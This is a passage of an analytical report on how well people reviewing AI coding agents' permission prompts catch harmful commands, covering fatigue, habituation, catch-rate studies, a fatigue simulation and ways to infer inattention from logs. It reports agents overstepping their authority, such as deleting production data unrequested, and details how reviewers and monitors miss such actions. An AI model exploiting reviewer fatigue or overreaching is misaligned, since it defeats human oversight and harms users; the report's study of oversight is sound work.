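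Unlike distraction, which ends when the other task does, overload lasts as long as prompts arrive faster than a person can deal with them. An overloaded reviewer may pay full attention and still lack the time to check every prompt, like the developer who could properly verify only 20 of 60 commands an hour. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the failures that concern safety researchers.

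Some of the experimental evidence on overload comes from vigilance research. In two of the four types of task that See and colleagues compared, the predicted loss of sensitivity grew from almost nothing to moderate or large as events came faster, but in the other two it shrank slightly. So a faster stream doesn't harm every kind of judgement, and watching lights or listening to tones is very different from reading shell commands. The shortage of time is a stronger argument than any of these experiments.

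### Deciding not to read

Some reviewers knowingly approve prompts without reading them, which may be a bad choice but isn't a failure of perception. If our developer spent 20 seconds on each of the 180 prompts, reading them would take an hour of the three-hour session. If the first fifty were all harmless and the work was due that afternoon, the developer might approve the rest unread. That would save more than 40 minutes, and customers would bear much of the damage if something went wrong.

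This choice is hard to tell from habituation, even for the person who makes it. In an experiment by Krol and colleagues, which Vance and colleagues review, 81% of participants ignored a warning about a download. Of those, 56% later said they did so because they saw warnings every day. That answer could have come from people who had stopped noticing warnings or from people who noticed this one and decided from experience that it wasn't worth their time.

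Incentives can influence a reviewer who rubber-stamps, but they help less when a reviewer fails to see the problem. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* compared the effects of reward and rarity in a search task and found that rarity affected performance more. People still found rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards were unequal than when they were equal. A deployer who praises reviewers for speed but never for refusing an action gives them the wrong incentives.

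### Remedies and fault

The table lists what is likely to help with each cause of inattention. The entries on overload, rubber-stamping and hiding the agent's description are inferences from how those problems work, and the judgements about fault are open to argument.

| Cause | What is likely to help | What is unlikely to be enough | Is the reviewer usually at fault? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline over a long watch | Breaks and feedback | Telling people to concentrate | No |
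| Habituation | Prompts that change in appearance | A night's rest | No |
| Rare targets | Bursts of planted errors with feedback, at the cost of more false alarms | Forcing slower answers | Seldom |
| Complacency | Fewer competing tasks | Simple practice | Partly |
| Automation bias | Showing the command before the agent's description | Training and instructions | Partly |
| Distraction | Prompts between tasks | Louder prompts in the middle of one | Depends on who chose the timing |
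| Overload | Fewer prompts, or more reviewers | More effort | No |
| Rubber-stamping | Enough time, and credit for refusals | Redesigned warnings | Yes, unless the workload left no real choice |

Rest can help a tired reviewer. Klein and Feltmate describe an experiment in which a 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced the decline in attention. Deployers have less reason to expect rest to fix habituation. Vance and colleagues found that some attention returned overnight, but not enough to offset the overall loss, and their brain scans showed no significant recovery on the fifth day. A developer who has just taken a lunch break may therefore be alert but still fail to notice the prompt.

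Reducing the number of prompts helps with overload, but its effect on the rare-target problem depends on which prompts are removed. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, ten of which are harmful. If a reviewer sees them all, 1% of the actions they review are harmful. If standing rules handle 800 of the harmless actions, the reviewer sees only 200, of which 5% are harmful. The higher rate should make harmful actions easier to catch, and the reviewer can give each prompt five times as much attention.

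Now suppose a classifier clears the same 800 harmless actions and also blocks nine of the ten harmful ones. The reviewer sees 191 prompts, of which one, or about 0.5%, is harmful. The company is much safer overall because nine harmful actions never reached the reviewer. But the reviewer is now more likely to miss the tenth, which already got past the classifier. A deployer who measured the reviewer's catch rate before installing the classifier can't assume the rate is the same afterwards.

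Planting errors could raise their prevalence again and would give reviewers feedback that ordinary work rarely provides. But it isn't clearly better than adding a second reviewer. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting catch trials, the equivalent of planted errors, didn't improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case.

A reasonable test of fault is whether the reviewer could have avoided the lapse by trying. Vigilance research suggests that often they couldn't. *Revisiting the Concept of Vigilance* reports that even highly motivated people found it hard to stay attentive during clock tests of more than two hours. Klein and Feltmate found a similar decline in rats and jumping spiders, which is hard to attribute to carelessness. Habituation is at least partly unconscious, and the radiologists who missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic were specialists doing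 their jobs.

Reviewers are still to blame for some lapses. The title of *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* suggests that even misses of rare targets depend partly on how much a person cares. A reviewer who watches a film while approving commands has chosen to be distracted, and none of these experiments excuses one who has an hour to spare but approves a deletion without checking it. But reviewers usually control only their own effort. The deployer can decide how many prompts arrive, what they look like, whether they interrupt other work and how long a shift lasts, so the deployer is responsible for many of the lapses that a reviewer's effort can't prevent.

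## How often approvers let harmful actions through, and what an approval is worth

Researchers have only begun to measure the catch rate for AI agents, which is the share of an agent's harmful actions that a reviewer refuses. Experiments with radar screens, mammograms and browser warnings help explain why people miss things, but a deployer can't use them to determine this rate. Anthropic published the most direct figure in August 2026, in the article announcing that Claude Code would use automated review by default.

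### Anthropic's tester study

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers answered permission prompts while working in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving the prompt never ran anything dangerous.

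The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. In a sample this size, chance alone could shift that figure by about two percentage points either way. Anthropic's automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

The testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as their sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The deletion in the invented case came at the 140th prompt, when these figures suggest a reviewer would refuse only about 5% of dangerous commands. Habituation is one possible explanation for the drop. But Anthropic doesn't say whether it placed the dangerous prompt at random. If quick, careless testers were more likely to have answered 50 prompts before it appeared, part of the drop comes from differences between testers rather than habituation.

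Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers refused only six that the classifier allowed. It follows that both stopped 137 commands and both let 110 through. So the testers caught about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only six of the 116 that it missed, or about 5%. A deployer who kept these testers as a second check behind the classifier would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937.

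The 13.6% may underestimate the rate among people doing real work. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command deleted something. Some may have noticed the danger but reasonably assumed that damage to a test environment wouldn't matter. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2% of practitioners said they were more likely to grant a permission in a controlled or isolated environment.

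On the other hand, the study used clearly dangerous commands, and real ones are often harder to recognise. Anthropic had written in March that an agent's overeager actions tend to look like reasonable problem-solving that goes beyond what the user authorised. People who refuse 13.6% of obvious dangers would probably refuse a smaller share of subtle ones. These two problems bias the figure in opposite directions, and we can't tell from the study which has the larger effect.

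The article also doesn't list the commands, so outsiders can't judge how clear the danger was. It doesn't report how often the testers or the classifier stopped harmless commands during the study, which matters because a reviewer who refused everything would score 100%. In Anthropic's earlier tests on its employees' ordinary work, the classifier's false alarm rate was 0.4%, but those tests used a different set of actions. The testers' occupation is also unclear, because they are described as professional testers in the text and as developers in a chart caption.

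Anthropic was also justifying a product change, and the result favours the product. Using an outside vendor reduces the risk of bias a little, but Anthropic decided what to compare and what to publish. Anthropic was more cautious in March, when it conceded that the classifier is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action. The August study doesn't contradict this, because it compares the classifier with how people typically approve actions.

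A day after the announcement, the programmer Simon Willison accepted on his blog that automated review is better than constant prompts, but pointed out that it would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through. He asked for more independent confirmation only of Anthropic's separate claims about malicious instructions in web pages and files. No independent replication or detailed criticism of the tester study has turned up. The study is good evidence that people often approve obviously dangerous commands, but much weaker evidence for any exact rate.

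### Refusals and harm in everyday use

Real users rarely refuse a permission prompt, though most of what they see is probably harmless. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 3% of permission prompts but 39% of Claude's plans. This shows that they are willing to refuse an agent, but the two rates aren't closely comparable, because a user may reject a plan simply to improve it, and a command to run the tests seldom needs improving. Anthropic reported a 93% approval rate for permission prompts in March and 97% in August, and doesn't explain the rise.

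Many actions never reach a reviewer, so the human catch rate for them is zero. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in the mode that skips permission prompts, and 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports of agents mishandling files, found that user review contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 80 of the reports, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. A prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, for instance, but the script can contain any code, so even an attentive reviewer who saw only that line couldn't have known whether to refuse. Every report describes a failure, so the analysis can't show how often reviewers catch harmful actions, but it suggests that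 better attention alone would leave some uncaught.

Anthropic also compared harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts whose owners had agreed to share their data. A language model graded how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had requested the action. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained an action that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that did harm on the level of deleting rows from a production database, compared with 2.4% of sessions with automated review. There was a gap at every level of severity that Anthropic tested.

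This comparison is weaker than the tester study because users chose their own mode. Those who follow Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes production changes themselves will do their riskiest work in manual mode, so manual sessions could contain more serious accidents even if the reviewers were excellent. Flagged sessions are also an unusual sample, and Anthropic doesn't say whether its systems flag both kinds of session equally readily. So the 6.3% is not the chance of serious harm in an ordinary session with manual approval, and we can't attribute the whole gap to inattentive reviewers.

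### When approval may express a preference

The non-programmers in Yan's experiment refused far more often than Anthropic's testers. All 113 supervised the same 18 actions as an assistant sorted email, booked an airport ride and finished planning a trip. Eleven of the actions were necessary for the user's request, and seven went beyond it.

One group of 34 people had to approve or refuse every action. Together they approved 96 of the 238 prompts they saw for out-of-task actions (40.3%), so they caught about 60%. They spent about eight seconds on each prompt.

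But an action outside the task isn't necessarily harmful or even unwelcome. In this group, 88.2% approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, while 20.6% approved a public post announcing that the user was travelling. Approval of the other five actions, which included buying $12 travel insurance and reading private messages, was between 32% and 36%. If these people had been clicking without looking, the approval rates should have been similar for every action. It seems more likely that many of them read the prompt about the airport, thought the call sounded useful and approved it. Without the airport call, the group's approval rate falls to 32.4%.

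Yan therefore separates whether an action falls within the assigned task from what the user wants. A user may want an action that is outside the task, or may want to be asked about one that the task plainly requires. When someone approves an out-of-task action because they want it, the approval gives new permission, so it would be wrong to count it as a failed check.

Preference doesn't explain everything, though. Before the simulated day, participants said which kinds of action they would never want the assistant to take on its own initiative. Participants in the group that set standing rules later saw 56 prompts for out-of-task actions they had ruled out in this way, and they approved 24 of them. They may have changed their minds when they saw the details, or they may not have been paying attention. Yan notes that the study can't show which.

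Participants also approved more out-of-task actions in the groups that saw fewer prompts. In the second group, an automated reviewer handled eight routine actions and passed the other ten to participants, seven of which were outside the task. Participants knew they would be prompted only when the assistant was unsure, yet they approved 46.1% of the out-of-task actions. The third group, which used standing rules, approved 66.8% of the out-of-task actions that reached a prompt. Results on rare targets would predict the opposite, since a larger share of the second group's prompts deserved a refusal. But 18 prompts may be too few to cause much habituation, and the third group's own rules determined which actions they saw. The study does show that reducing the number of prompts doesn't guarantee better decisions about the rest.

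This setting was also artificial. The assistant spent no real money and read no real messages, and the session took about 11 minutes. Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control, although the level of protection differed between groups.

### What developers say about their own reviews

In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% of developers said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully than others, and 33.6% said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. These answers show what developers believe they do, but they can't measure how many harmful actions developers catch. If reviewers reliably gave riskier requests more attention, they could skim most prompts and still catch the dangerous ones. Anthropic's result suggests that this doesn't work nearly so well, at least when nothing is at stake.

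*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) examines whether developers who carefully check an agent's code are equally careful about its actions. A command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the finished code, so even a perfect code review would miss it.

A survey in August and September 2026 covered 203 developers. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 64 (61%) also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 67% among the other developers, and the difference was not statistically significant. The main exception was developers who inspected diffs, the line-by-line comparisons of old and new code. They were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action, including destructive commands, without close review.

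Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to make developers more careful. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who didn't. This association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear about more incidents and approve more actions. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported approving actions less carefully than others did for six of the seven types of action.

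These answers need some care because the sample wasn't representative, and Wu and colleagues kept only 203 of 583 submissions after removing duplicates, rushed answers and other suspect responses. Approving a familiar action without close review can also be sensible, such as when a developer has no worries about an agent reading public documentation. But 21% of respondents said they often approved requests to read secrets or other sensitive files without close review, which is harder to defend.

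Interviews suggest that developers put most of their effort into checking finished work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews from the summer of 2025 with 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. The developers set limits in advance, planned the work with the agent and reviewed the results, but rarely watched the agent run. Most never actively looked at its reasoning, and those who did tended to glance at it.

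Some developers reviewed the results carefully. According to Dhanorkar and colleagues, one reported reading and approving every line of code because coworkers would rely on them to know how it worked. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that developers skipped live monitoring partly because they gave agents small tasks that finished quickly. But a later review, however careful, wouldn't have saved the table in the invented case.

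### What one approval is worth as evidence

Suppose that an investigator wants to know whether an action was harmful and learns only that a reviewer approved it. How much should that reassure them? Bayes' rule gives the answer:

odds of harm after approval = odds of harm before approval × P(approve given harmful) / P(approve given safe)

The fraction is a likelihood ratio. If it equals 1, the reviewer is as likely to approve a harmful action as a safe one, so an approval is not evidence either way. The closer the ratio is to zero, the stronger the evidence an approval provides that the action is safe.

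The top of the fraction is 1 minus the catch rate. For the bottom we can use 0.97, the share of all prompts that Claude Code users approve, because harmful actions are probably too rare to affect that share much. In the table, we assume a starting risk of 1 in 1,000 that a proposed action is harmful. We also assume the 80% catch rate, to show what a good reviewer would achieve.

| Reviewer | Catch rate | Likelihood ratio | Risk of harm after approval |
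|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers, early in a session | 17% | 0.86 | 1 in 1,170 |
| Anthropic's testers, overall | 13.6% | 0.89 | 1 in 1,120 |
| Anthropic's testers, after 50 or more prompts | 5% | 0.98 | 1 in 1,020 |
| A good reviewer (assumed) | 80% | 0.21 | 1 in 4,850 |

If an agent proposes 100,000 actions and 100 of them are harmful, a reviewer who catches 13.6% of the harmful ones approves about 86 of them, along with roughly 96,900 of the 99,900 safe ones. The approved actions are nearly as risky as unreviewed ones. To cut the odds of harm tenfold, a reviewer would have to catch about 90% of the harmful actions.

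The calculation combines real users' approvals with paid testers' refusals, which isn't ideal but makes little difference to the conclusion. The testers' overall ratio would be 0.86 if they approved every safe command, and 1 if they refused safe commands as often as dangerous ones. The true ratio lies between those values unless the testers were more suspicious of safe commands, so an approval from such a reviewer is weak evidence at best that a command is safe.

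Yan's experiment allows a cleaner calculation because the same people judged both kinds of action. Those who answered every prompt approved 40.3% of the actions that went beyond the user's request and about 94% of the required ones, a ratio of about 0.43. Their approvals gave useful information, but about 21% of the actions they approved were still outside the task, compared with 39% of all actions before approval.

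A low catch rate also means that people spend more time reviewing for each harmful action they stop. If 1 in 1,000 actions is harmful and reviewers catch 13.6% of those, they must answer about 7,350 prompts to stop one, which takes roughly ten hours at five seconds a prompt. Whether that time is well spent depends on the harm prevented. It may be worthwhile to save a company's database, but not to keep a scratch file from being overwritten.

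Refusals carry more information than approvals. With the same figures, a refusal multiplies the odds of harm by about 4.5, which raises the risk from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 220. Most refused actions would still be harmless, and users refuse actions for many reasons besides danger. But if a log contains a few refusals among thousands of approvals, the refusals are the better place to start looking for harmful actions.

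How much an approval tells us also depends on the starting risk. Suppose that one in ten commands to delete a live database table is a mistake. If a reviewer who catches 5% of mistakes approves the command, the risk falls from 10% to 9.8%. If the assumed good reviewer approves it, the risk falls to 2.2%. An investigator who knew only that the developer had approved the deletion at the 140th prompt should be almost as worried as if nobody had reviewed it.

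By the same method, a command that passes the automated classifier has about a 1 in 9,050 chance of being harmful, using the 89% catch rate from the tester study and the 0.4% false-alarm rate from Anthropic's internal traffic. Using the classifier's 17% miss rate on the 52 real cases of overreach instead, the chance is about 1 in 5,850. These figures come from different tests and could be well off for another company's work. But the classifier would have to do far worse than in either test before its approval meant as little as a typical tester's.

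### When asking about everything is less safe

If reviewers get worse with every prompt, asking them about more actions could let more harm through. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates this effect. In the simulation, an automated guard gives each proposed action a risk score, allows those below a threshold, and escalates the rest to a person.

The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a fixed number of prompts, and then gets steadily less reliable. In symbols, the reviewer's reliability after ℓ prompts is

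r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

where C is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, for example, the reviewer catches everything for the first 25 prompts, half of the dangerous actions by the 50th prompt, and 20% from the 65th onwards.

Turan ran the model on 125 coding-agent actions. He had labelled each by hand as safe, needing approval or deserving a block, and he counted the last two groups as dangerous. A dangerous action can get through if the guard allows it without asking or if a tired reviewer approves it. Lowering the threshold reduces the guard's failures but increases the reviewer's, so the safest threshold lies between the extremes.

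| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if the guard escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 prompts | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 prompts | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 prompts | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In all three cases, escalating everything is less safe than escalating some actions. Turan states that this result follows from his assumption that the reviewer tires, and that he didn't fit the fatigue curve to data from real people. If the simulated reviewer's reliability stayed constant, even at 13.6%, escalating everything would let the least harm through, because each extra prompt would be another chance to catch a harmful action.

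The percentages aren't forecasts either. Two-thirds of the actions in his set are dangerous, but a real agent proposes mostly harmless ones. The simulated reviewer also starts out perfect, whereas Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% even early in their sessions.

Deciding what counts as dangerous is also difficult. Turan had a language model label the 125 actions in the roles of three reviewers with different attitudes to risk. The cautious reviewer marked 45 as safe, and the pragmatic one marked 87. Human reviewers might agree more closely than these three did, or less. Either way, people will disagree about whether some approvals were lapses or sound decisions.

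A rough calculation with Anthropic's figures shows when asking an imperfect reviewer about fewer actions would work. Suppose an agent proposes 100 actions, with the dangerous ones spread evenly among them, and the reviewer catches 17% of the dangerous actions in the first 50 prompts and 5% after that. A reviewer who sees all 100 catches 11% of the dangerous actions on average. A reviewer who sees only 50, picked at random, catches 17% of the dangerous actions among those but never sees the other 50. That makes 8.5% overall, which is worse than asking about everything.

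Showing the reviewer fewer prompts is safer only if the 50 that reach them include at least 65% of the dangerous actions. A filter as good as Anthropic's classifier was in the tester study would easily meet that threshold. But a deployer with such a filter would stop far more harm by using it to block those actions than by passing them to a reviewer who approves 83% of them.

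## Inferring inattention from approval logs

A deployer can't learn from catch rates in experiments how closely its own reviewers read their prompts. It has to look at records of their work, if it keeps any. Wu and colleagues found that only 41 of the 203 developers they surveyed logged or audited agent actions. Even good logs contain little more than keypresses and times, so the deployer has to infer attention from behaviour.

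Mitchell and colleagues propose several signs of inattention, some of which are much better evidence than others. Review times may fall while the approval rate stays the same, or fail to rise as the agent's work becomes more complex. Reviewers may disagree with the agent less and less, stop asking for information when the stakes go up, or miss planted errors.

### Approval rates and long runs of approvals

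The approval rate is the easiest figure to calculate, but on its own it provides little evidence of whether a reviewer was paying attention. If 99% of an agent's actions are safe, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of all actions, and a reviewer who approves everything without looking approves 100%. A reviewer who refuses one action in a hundred at random has the same approval rate as the perfect reviewer but lets nearly all of the harmful actions through.

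Anthropic argues that an approval rate of 97% suggests many users approve prompts by reflex, though it concedes that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. That concession greatly weakens the argument, because if 1% of commands are harmful, users who refuse 3% could be stopping every harmful one. The evidence that they probably aren't comes from Anthropic's tester study, not from the approval rate.

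Hospitals have the same problem with software that warns doctors about risky prescriptions. Doctors override between 49% and 96% of these alerts, according to *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, but often with good reason. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* warns against equating overrides with inattention, because the alert may be a duplicate or the doctor may know of an exception. It advises managers to also monitor response times, reasons for overrides and patient outcomes. *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* had no record of reasons or outcomes, so it couldn't determine which overrides were appropriate. It suggested using eye trackers to find out whether doctors had paid attention to the alerts at all.

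A refusal rate is more useful when the deployer has an independent estimate of how often the agent proposes harmful actions. The share of harmful actions a reviewer catches can't be higher than the refusal rate divided by the share of proposed actions that are harmful. If an audit finds that 2% of proposed actions are harmful and a reviewer refuses 0.1% of prompts, the reviewer is catching at most 5% of the harmful actions. If the reviewer refuses 3%, any catch rate is possible.

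*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) goes further and holds that an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate isn't reviewing. That inference is sound over thousands of decisions, but a single session may be too short to support it. If each action has a probability q of being harmful, a perfect reviewer approves n actions in a row with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. The developer in the invented case approved all 180 commands. A perfect reviewer would do the same in 16% of such sessions if 1% of commands are harmful, and in 84% if 0.1% are.

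The developer's unbroken run of approvals is about six times as likely from someone who approves everything as from a perfect reviewer if 1% of prompts are harmful, but only 1.2 times as likely if 0.1% are. If q is the fraction of prompts that are harmful, a perfect reviewer needs about 3/q prompts to have a 95% chance of refusing at least one. That is 300 prompts at a harm rate of 1% and 3,000 at 0.1%.

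### Decision time

Adults read ordinary prose at roughly 240 words a minute. At that speed, reading the 60-word deletion prompt would take 15 seconds. The developer approved it after 1.5 seconds, enough time to read about six words.

This rules out a full reading, but the developer may not have needed one. Permission prompts repeat some wording, such as the title and the closing question. If 40 of the 60 words were the same in every prompt, the remaining 20 would take five seconds to read. A deployer who calculates a minimum reading time should therefore count only the words that change.

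A decision time longer than the minimum doesn't show that the reviewer understood the action either. A reviewer can read `python3 setup.py`, one of the opaque commands in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, in half a second, but might need an hour to read the script it runs.

Faster decisions can also be better ones. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) tested a prompt that explained what the pending action would complete when combined with the agent's earlier actions. People who used it understood more and decided faster than people who had the same evidence in an ordinary log. They also approved fewer unsafe actions, though that difference was uncertain given the sample size. A deployer who looked only at decision times might have wrongly concluded that the prompt had made people careless.

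It often helps more to compare reviewers with themselves. A reviewer who spends two seconds on a test run and 20 on a deletion is responding to the content of the prompts, however fast they read. In a mathematical model of checking, Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works out how long a sensible person should look for an error. The chance of finding an error that is there within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find one. The best checking time is then

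V = κ × ln(q/q†), where q† = κ/(c − R)

if the error rate q is above q†, and zero otherwise. Here c is the cost of a missed error and R the cost of fixing one that the reviewer finds, both in minutes of work.

Suppose it takes an average of one minute to find a mistake in a command, missing a mistake wastes ten hours, and refusing a bad command wastes no time. Then q† is 1 in 600. If one in ten deletions is a mistake, the reviewer should spend about four minutes on each. If something is wrong with one test run in 1,000, the reviewer should only glance at each one to confirm that it is a test run. A careful reviewer may therefore approve many commands quickly. It is more worrying when dangerous commands get the same two seconds as everything else. "Complexity" here should mean risk, not length, because a command that deletes a whole folder can be very short.

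### Thresholds from educational testing

Testing researchers have worked on a similar problem. Students with nothing at stake in a test sometimes answer without reading the question, a behavior known as rapid guessing. Researchers set a threshold time for each question and treat faster answers as guesses. A student's response-time effort is the share of their answers that are slower than the threshold.

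One common rule, which *Changes in the Speed–Ability Relation Through Different Treatments of Rapid Guessing* applied, sets the threshold at 10% of the average time people spend on a question, up to a maximum of ten seconds. The rule is deliberately cautious, so it seldom mistakes a real answer for a guess but may miss some guesses.

*How Do Test Takers Interact With Simulation-Based Tasks?* describes a method that uses the accuracy of answers as well as response time. People who guess on a question with four options are right about 25% of the time. The researcher looks for a response time below which answers are no more accurate than guesses and above which they are clearly more accurate. This helps confirm that the fast answers were guesses.

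Approval logs lack this confirmation because nobody knows the right answer to most prompts. A deployer could supply it by planting errors and looking for the decision time below which reviewers refuse them no more often than they refuse safe commands. This would take many planted errors, but without them any threshold for inattention is partly a guess.

### A worked example with two kinds of approval

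Any threshold will misclassify some answers, because the response times of attentive and inattentive people overlap. *Misclassification Produced by Rapid-Guessing Identification Methods and Their Suitability Under Various Conditions* (Holopainen, Metsämuuronen and colleagues, 2026) compared five methods on simulated tests. The most robust method when the simulated test-takers included rapid guessers was a log-normal mixture, which treats response times as coming from two groups, each forming a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

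Wu and colleagues used such a mixture to remove careless answers from their survey. Their first idea was to exclude anyone who took less than 12 minutes, half the median time in a pilot. They then fitted a mixture to the completion times of 379 people recruited mainly through social media, and found that someone who took 13.2 minutes was equally likely to belong to either group. The two cutoffs are close, which is reassuring, but neither proves that everyone below it was careless.

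The same method can be applied to the developer's session with some illustrative values. Suppose that 60% of approvals are inattentive, with a median decision time of 1.5 seconds and a log-standard deviation (the spread on the logarithmic scale) of 0.5. The other 40% are attentive, with a median of 12 seconds and a log-standard deviation of 0.6. The probability that an approval after t seconds was inattentive is

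P(inattentive | t) = 0.6 f₁(t) / (0.6 f₁(t) + 0.4 f₂(t))

where f₁ describes the inattentive times and f₂ the attentive ones. For a group with median m and log-standard deviation s,

f(t) = exp(−(ln t − ln m)² / 2s²) / (t s √(2π))

At 1.5 seconds, f₁ is 0.532 and f₂ is only 0.0011, so nearly all of the probability falls on inattention.

| Decision time | Probability of inattention |
|---|---|
| 1.5 seconds | 99.9% |
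| 4.2 seconds | 50% |
| 5 seconds | 22% |
| 12 seconds | Under 0.1% |

How strongly the 99.9% counts against the developer depends on several assumptions. We assumed that there are only two kinds of approval, attentive and inattentive, and that every prompt has the same 60% chance of an inattentive one, whether it concerns a test run or a deletion. We also assumed that attentive reviewers take about as long over an expected command as over a surprising one. Software can find a fast group and a slow group in the data, but we decided to call the fast group inattentive.

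The result is quite sensitive to these assumptions. Suppose the developer expected the deletion, and attentive people take a median of three seconds to approve a command they expect. The probability that a 1.5-second approval was inattentive then drops to 78%. If the developer also pays attention to 90% of such prompts instead of 40%, the probability drops to 21%.

The 10% rule from educational testing would not flag this approval. The average decision time in the model is about 6.8 seconds, so the rule's threshold would be 0.68 seconds, and only about 6% of the inattentive approvals would fall below it. The rule protects students from false accusations, but it misses most rubber-stamping when rubber-stamping is common enough to lower the average decision time.

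### Details that nobody opened

If an approval prompt has a button that shows the full script or the list of affected files, a log can record whether the reviewer pressed it. A reviewer who approves a script without opening it can't know what it will do, unless they have seen it somewhere else. Opening the script is weaker evidence that the reviewer knew what it would do, because people can open a file without reading it.

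In an experiment on AI reviewers, Lijo found a clear link between looking things up and catching errors. The reviewer model checked short financial briefs, each with nine figures, against company filings. When Lijo told it that errors were ten times rarer than they were, it checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it was given the true rate. The extra misses came entirely from checking fewer figures. People may well behave differently, but the example shows why a record of what a reviewer checked can be more informative than a record of how long they took.

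Most permission prompts have no further details for the reviewer to open. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), the typical prompt in current products is a raw command on a single line. A deployer who wants to treat unopened details as a sign of inattention would first have to redesign the prompt. The redesign might be worthwhile anyway, because it would give reviewers more information.

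### Planted errors as a measure

A planted error tests directly whether a reviewer notices problems. Airports have tested baggage screeners this way for years. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes systems that insert stored X-ray images of guns, knives or bombs into the images of passengers' bags. Real threats are so rare that an airport could otherwise wait years to learn whether a screener would spot one. Many countries require these systems, and airports also use them to identify screeners who don't detect enough threats.

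Anthropic's tester study applied the same idea to a permission prompt. It swapped only the text, and this method would also suit a working approval gate.

Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026) compared planted errors with ordinary log measures in *To Tab or Not to Tab*. They built a tool that suggests single lines of code and had 55 students use it on a programming problem. The students didn't know in advance that some suggestions were deliberately wrong, such as one that counted down where the student needed to count up.

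Students who accepted a larger share of all suggestions with a single keypress also accepted more of the wrong ones (rank correlation 0.73). Average viewing time correlated only weakly with failed checks (−0.26), and a correlation that small could plausibly be chance in a sample of 55. Hutchison and colleagues point out that a short viewing time may reflect expertise, and conclude that no single measure reliably captures critical engagement.

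The 0.73 is less impressive than it looks because the two measures overlap by construction. Someone who accepts nearly everything will also accept nearly all of the planted errors. Students could also pass a check by ignoring the suggestion, and on average they ignored about twice as many suggestions as they accepted. A distracted student would therefore tend to pass, but a reviewer who presses "yes" just to get rid of a prompt would fail.

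One planted error proves little about a reviewer, because attentive people miss things too. Lijo applies a statistical rule to audits of AI drafts that says you need about 3/q tests in a row without a failure to be 95% confident that an error rate is below q. A deployer who wants to show that a reviewer misses fewer than 10% of planted errors needs the reviewer to catch 29 in a row. At one planted error a week, that would take more than six months.

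The planted errors also have to be realistic. Riz à Porta and colleagues note that inserted images sometimes contain visual flaws or show implausible scenes, which could make them less effective. Similarly, if a planted command mentions a database the company doesn't have, reviewers could catch it by recognising that it is a test. Where the errors are inserted affects what they measure. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes spreading them across all of an AI company's agent activity and counting those that neither the automated monitors nor the human reviewers find, which measures the whole system. To measure the reviewers alone, a deployer would have to insert the errors after the automated checks.

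### Activity that looks like checking

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of how attention appears in the records of people using agents. It examined reviews of finished code rather than permission prompts, so its measures cover minutes of work instead of seconds.

Thirty-six participants used a coding agent on six short Python tasks each. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a defect that made the automatic checks fail in two, and had a silent defect, which the checks didn't reveal, in two. Participants were told in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality. In one silent defect, a program that added up a customer's charges ignored refunds instead of subtracting them.

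In the 71 silent-defect tasks with usable results, participants caught and fixed the defect in 28 and missed it or failed to fix it in 43. They were mostly confident either way. In 34 of the 43 failures (79%), they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. A deployer would therefore learn little by asking reviewers how sure they are.

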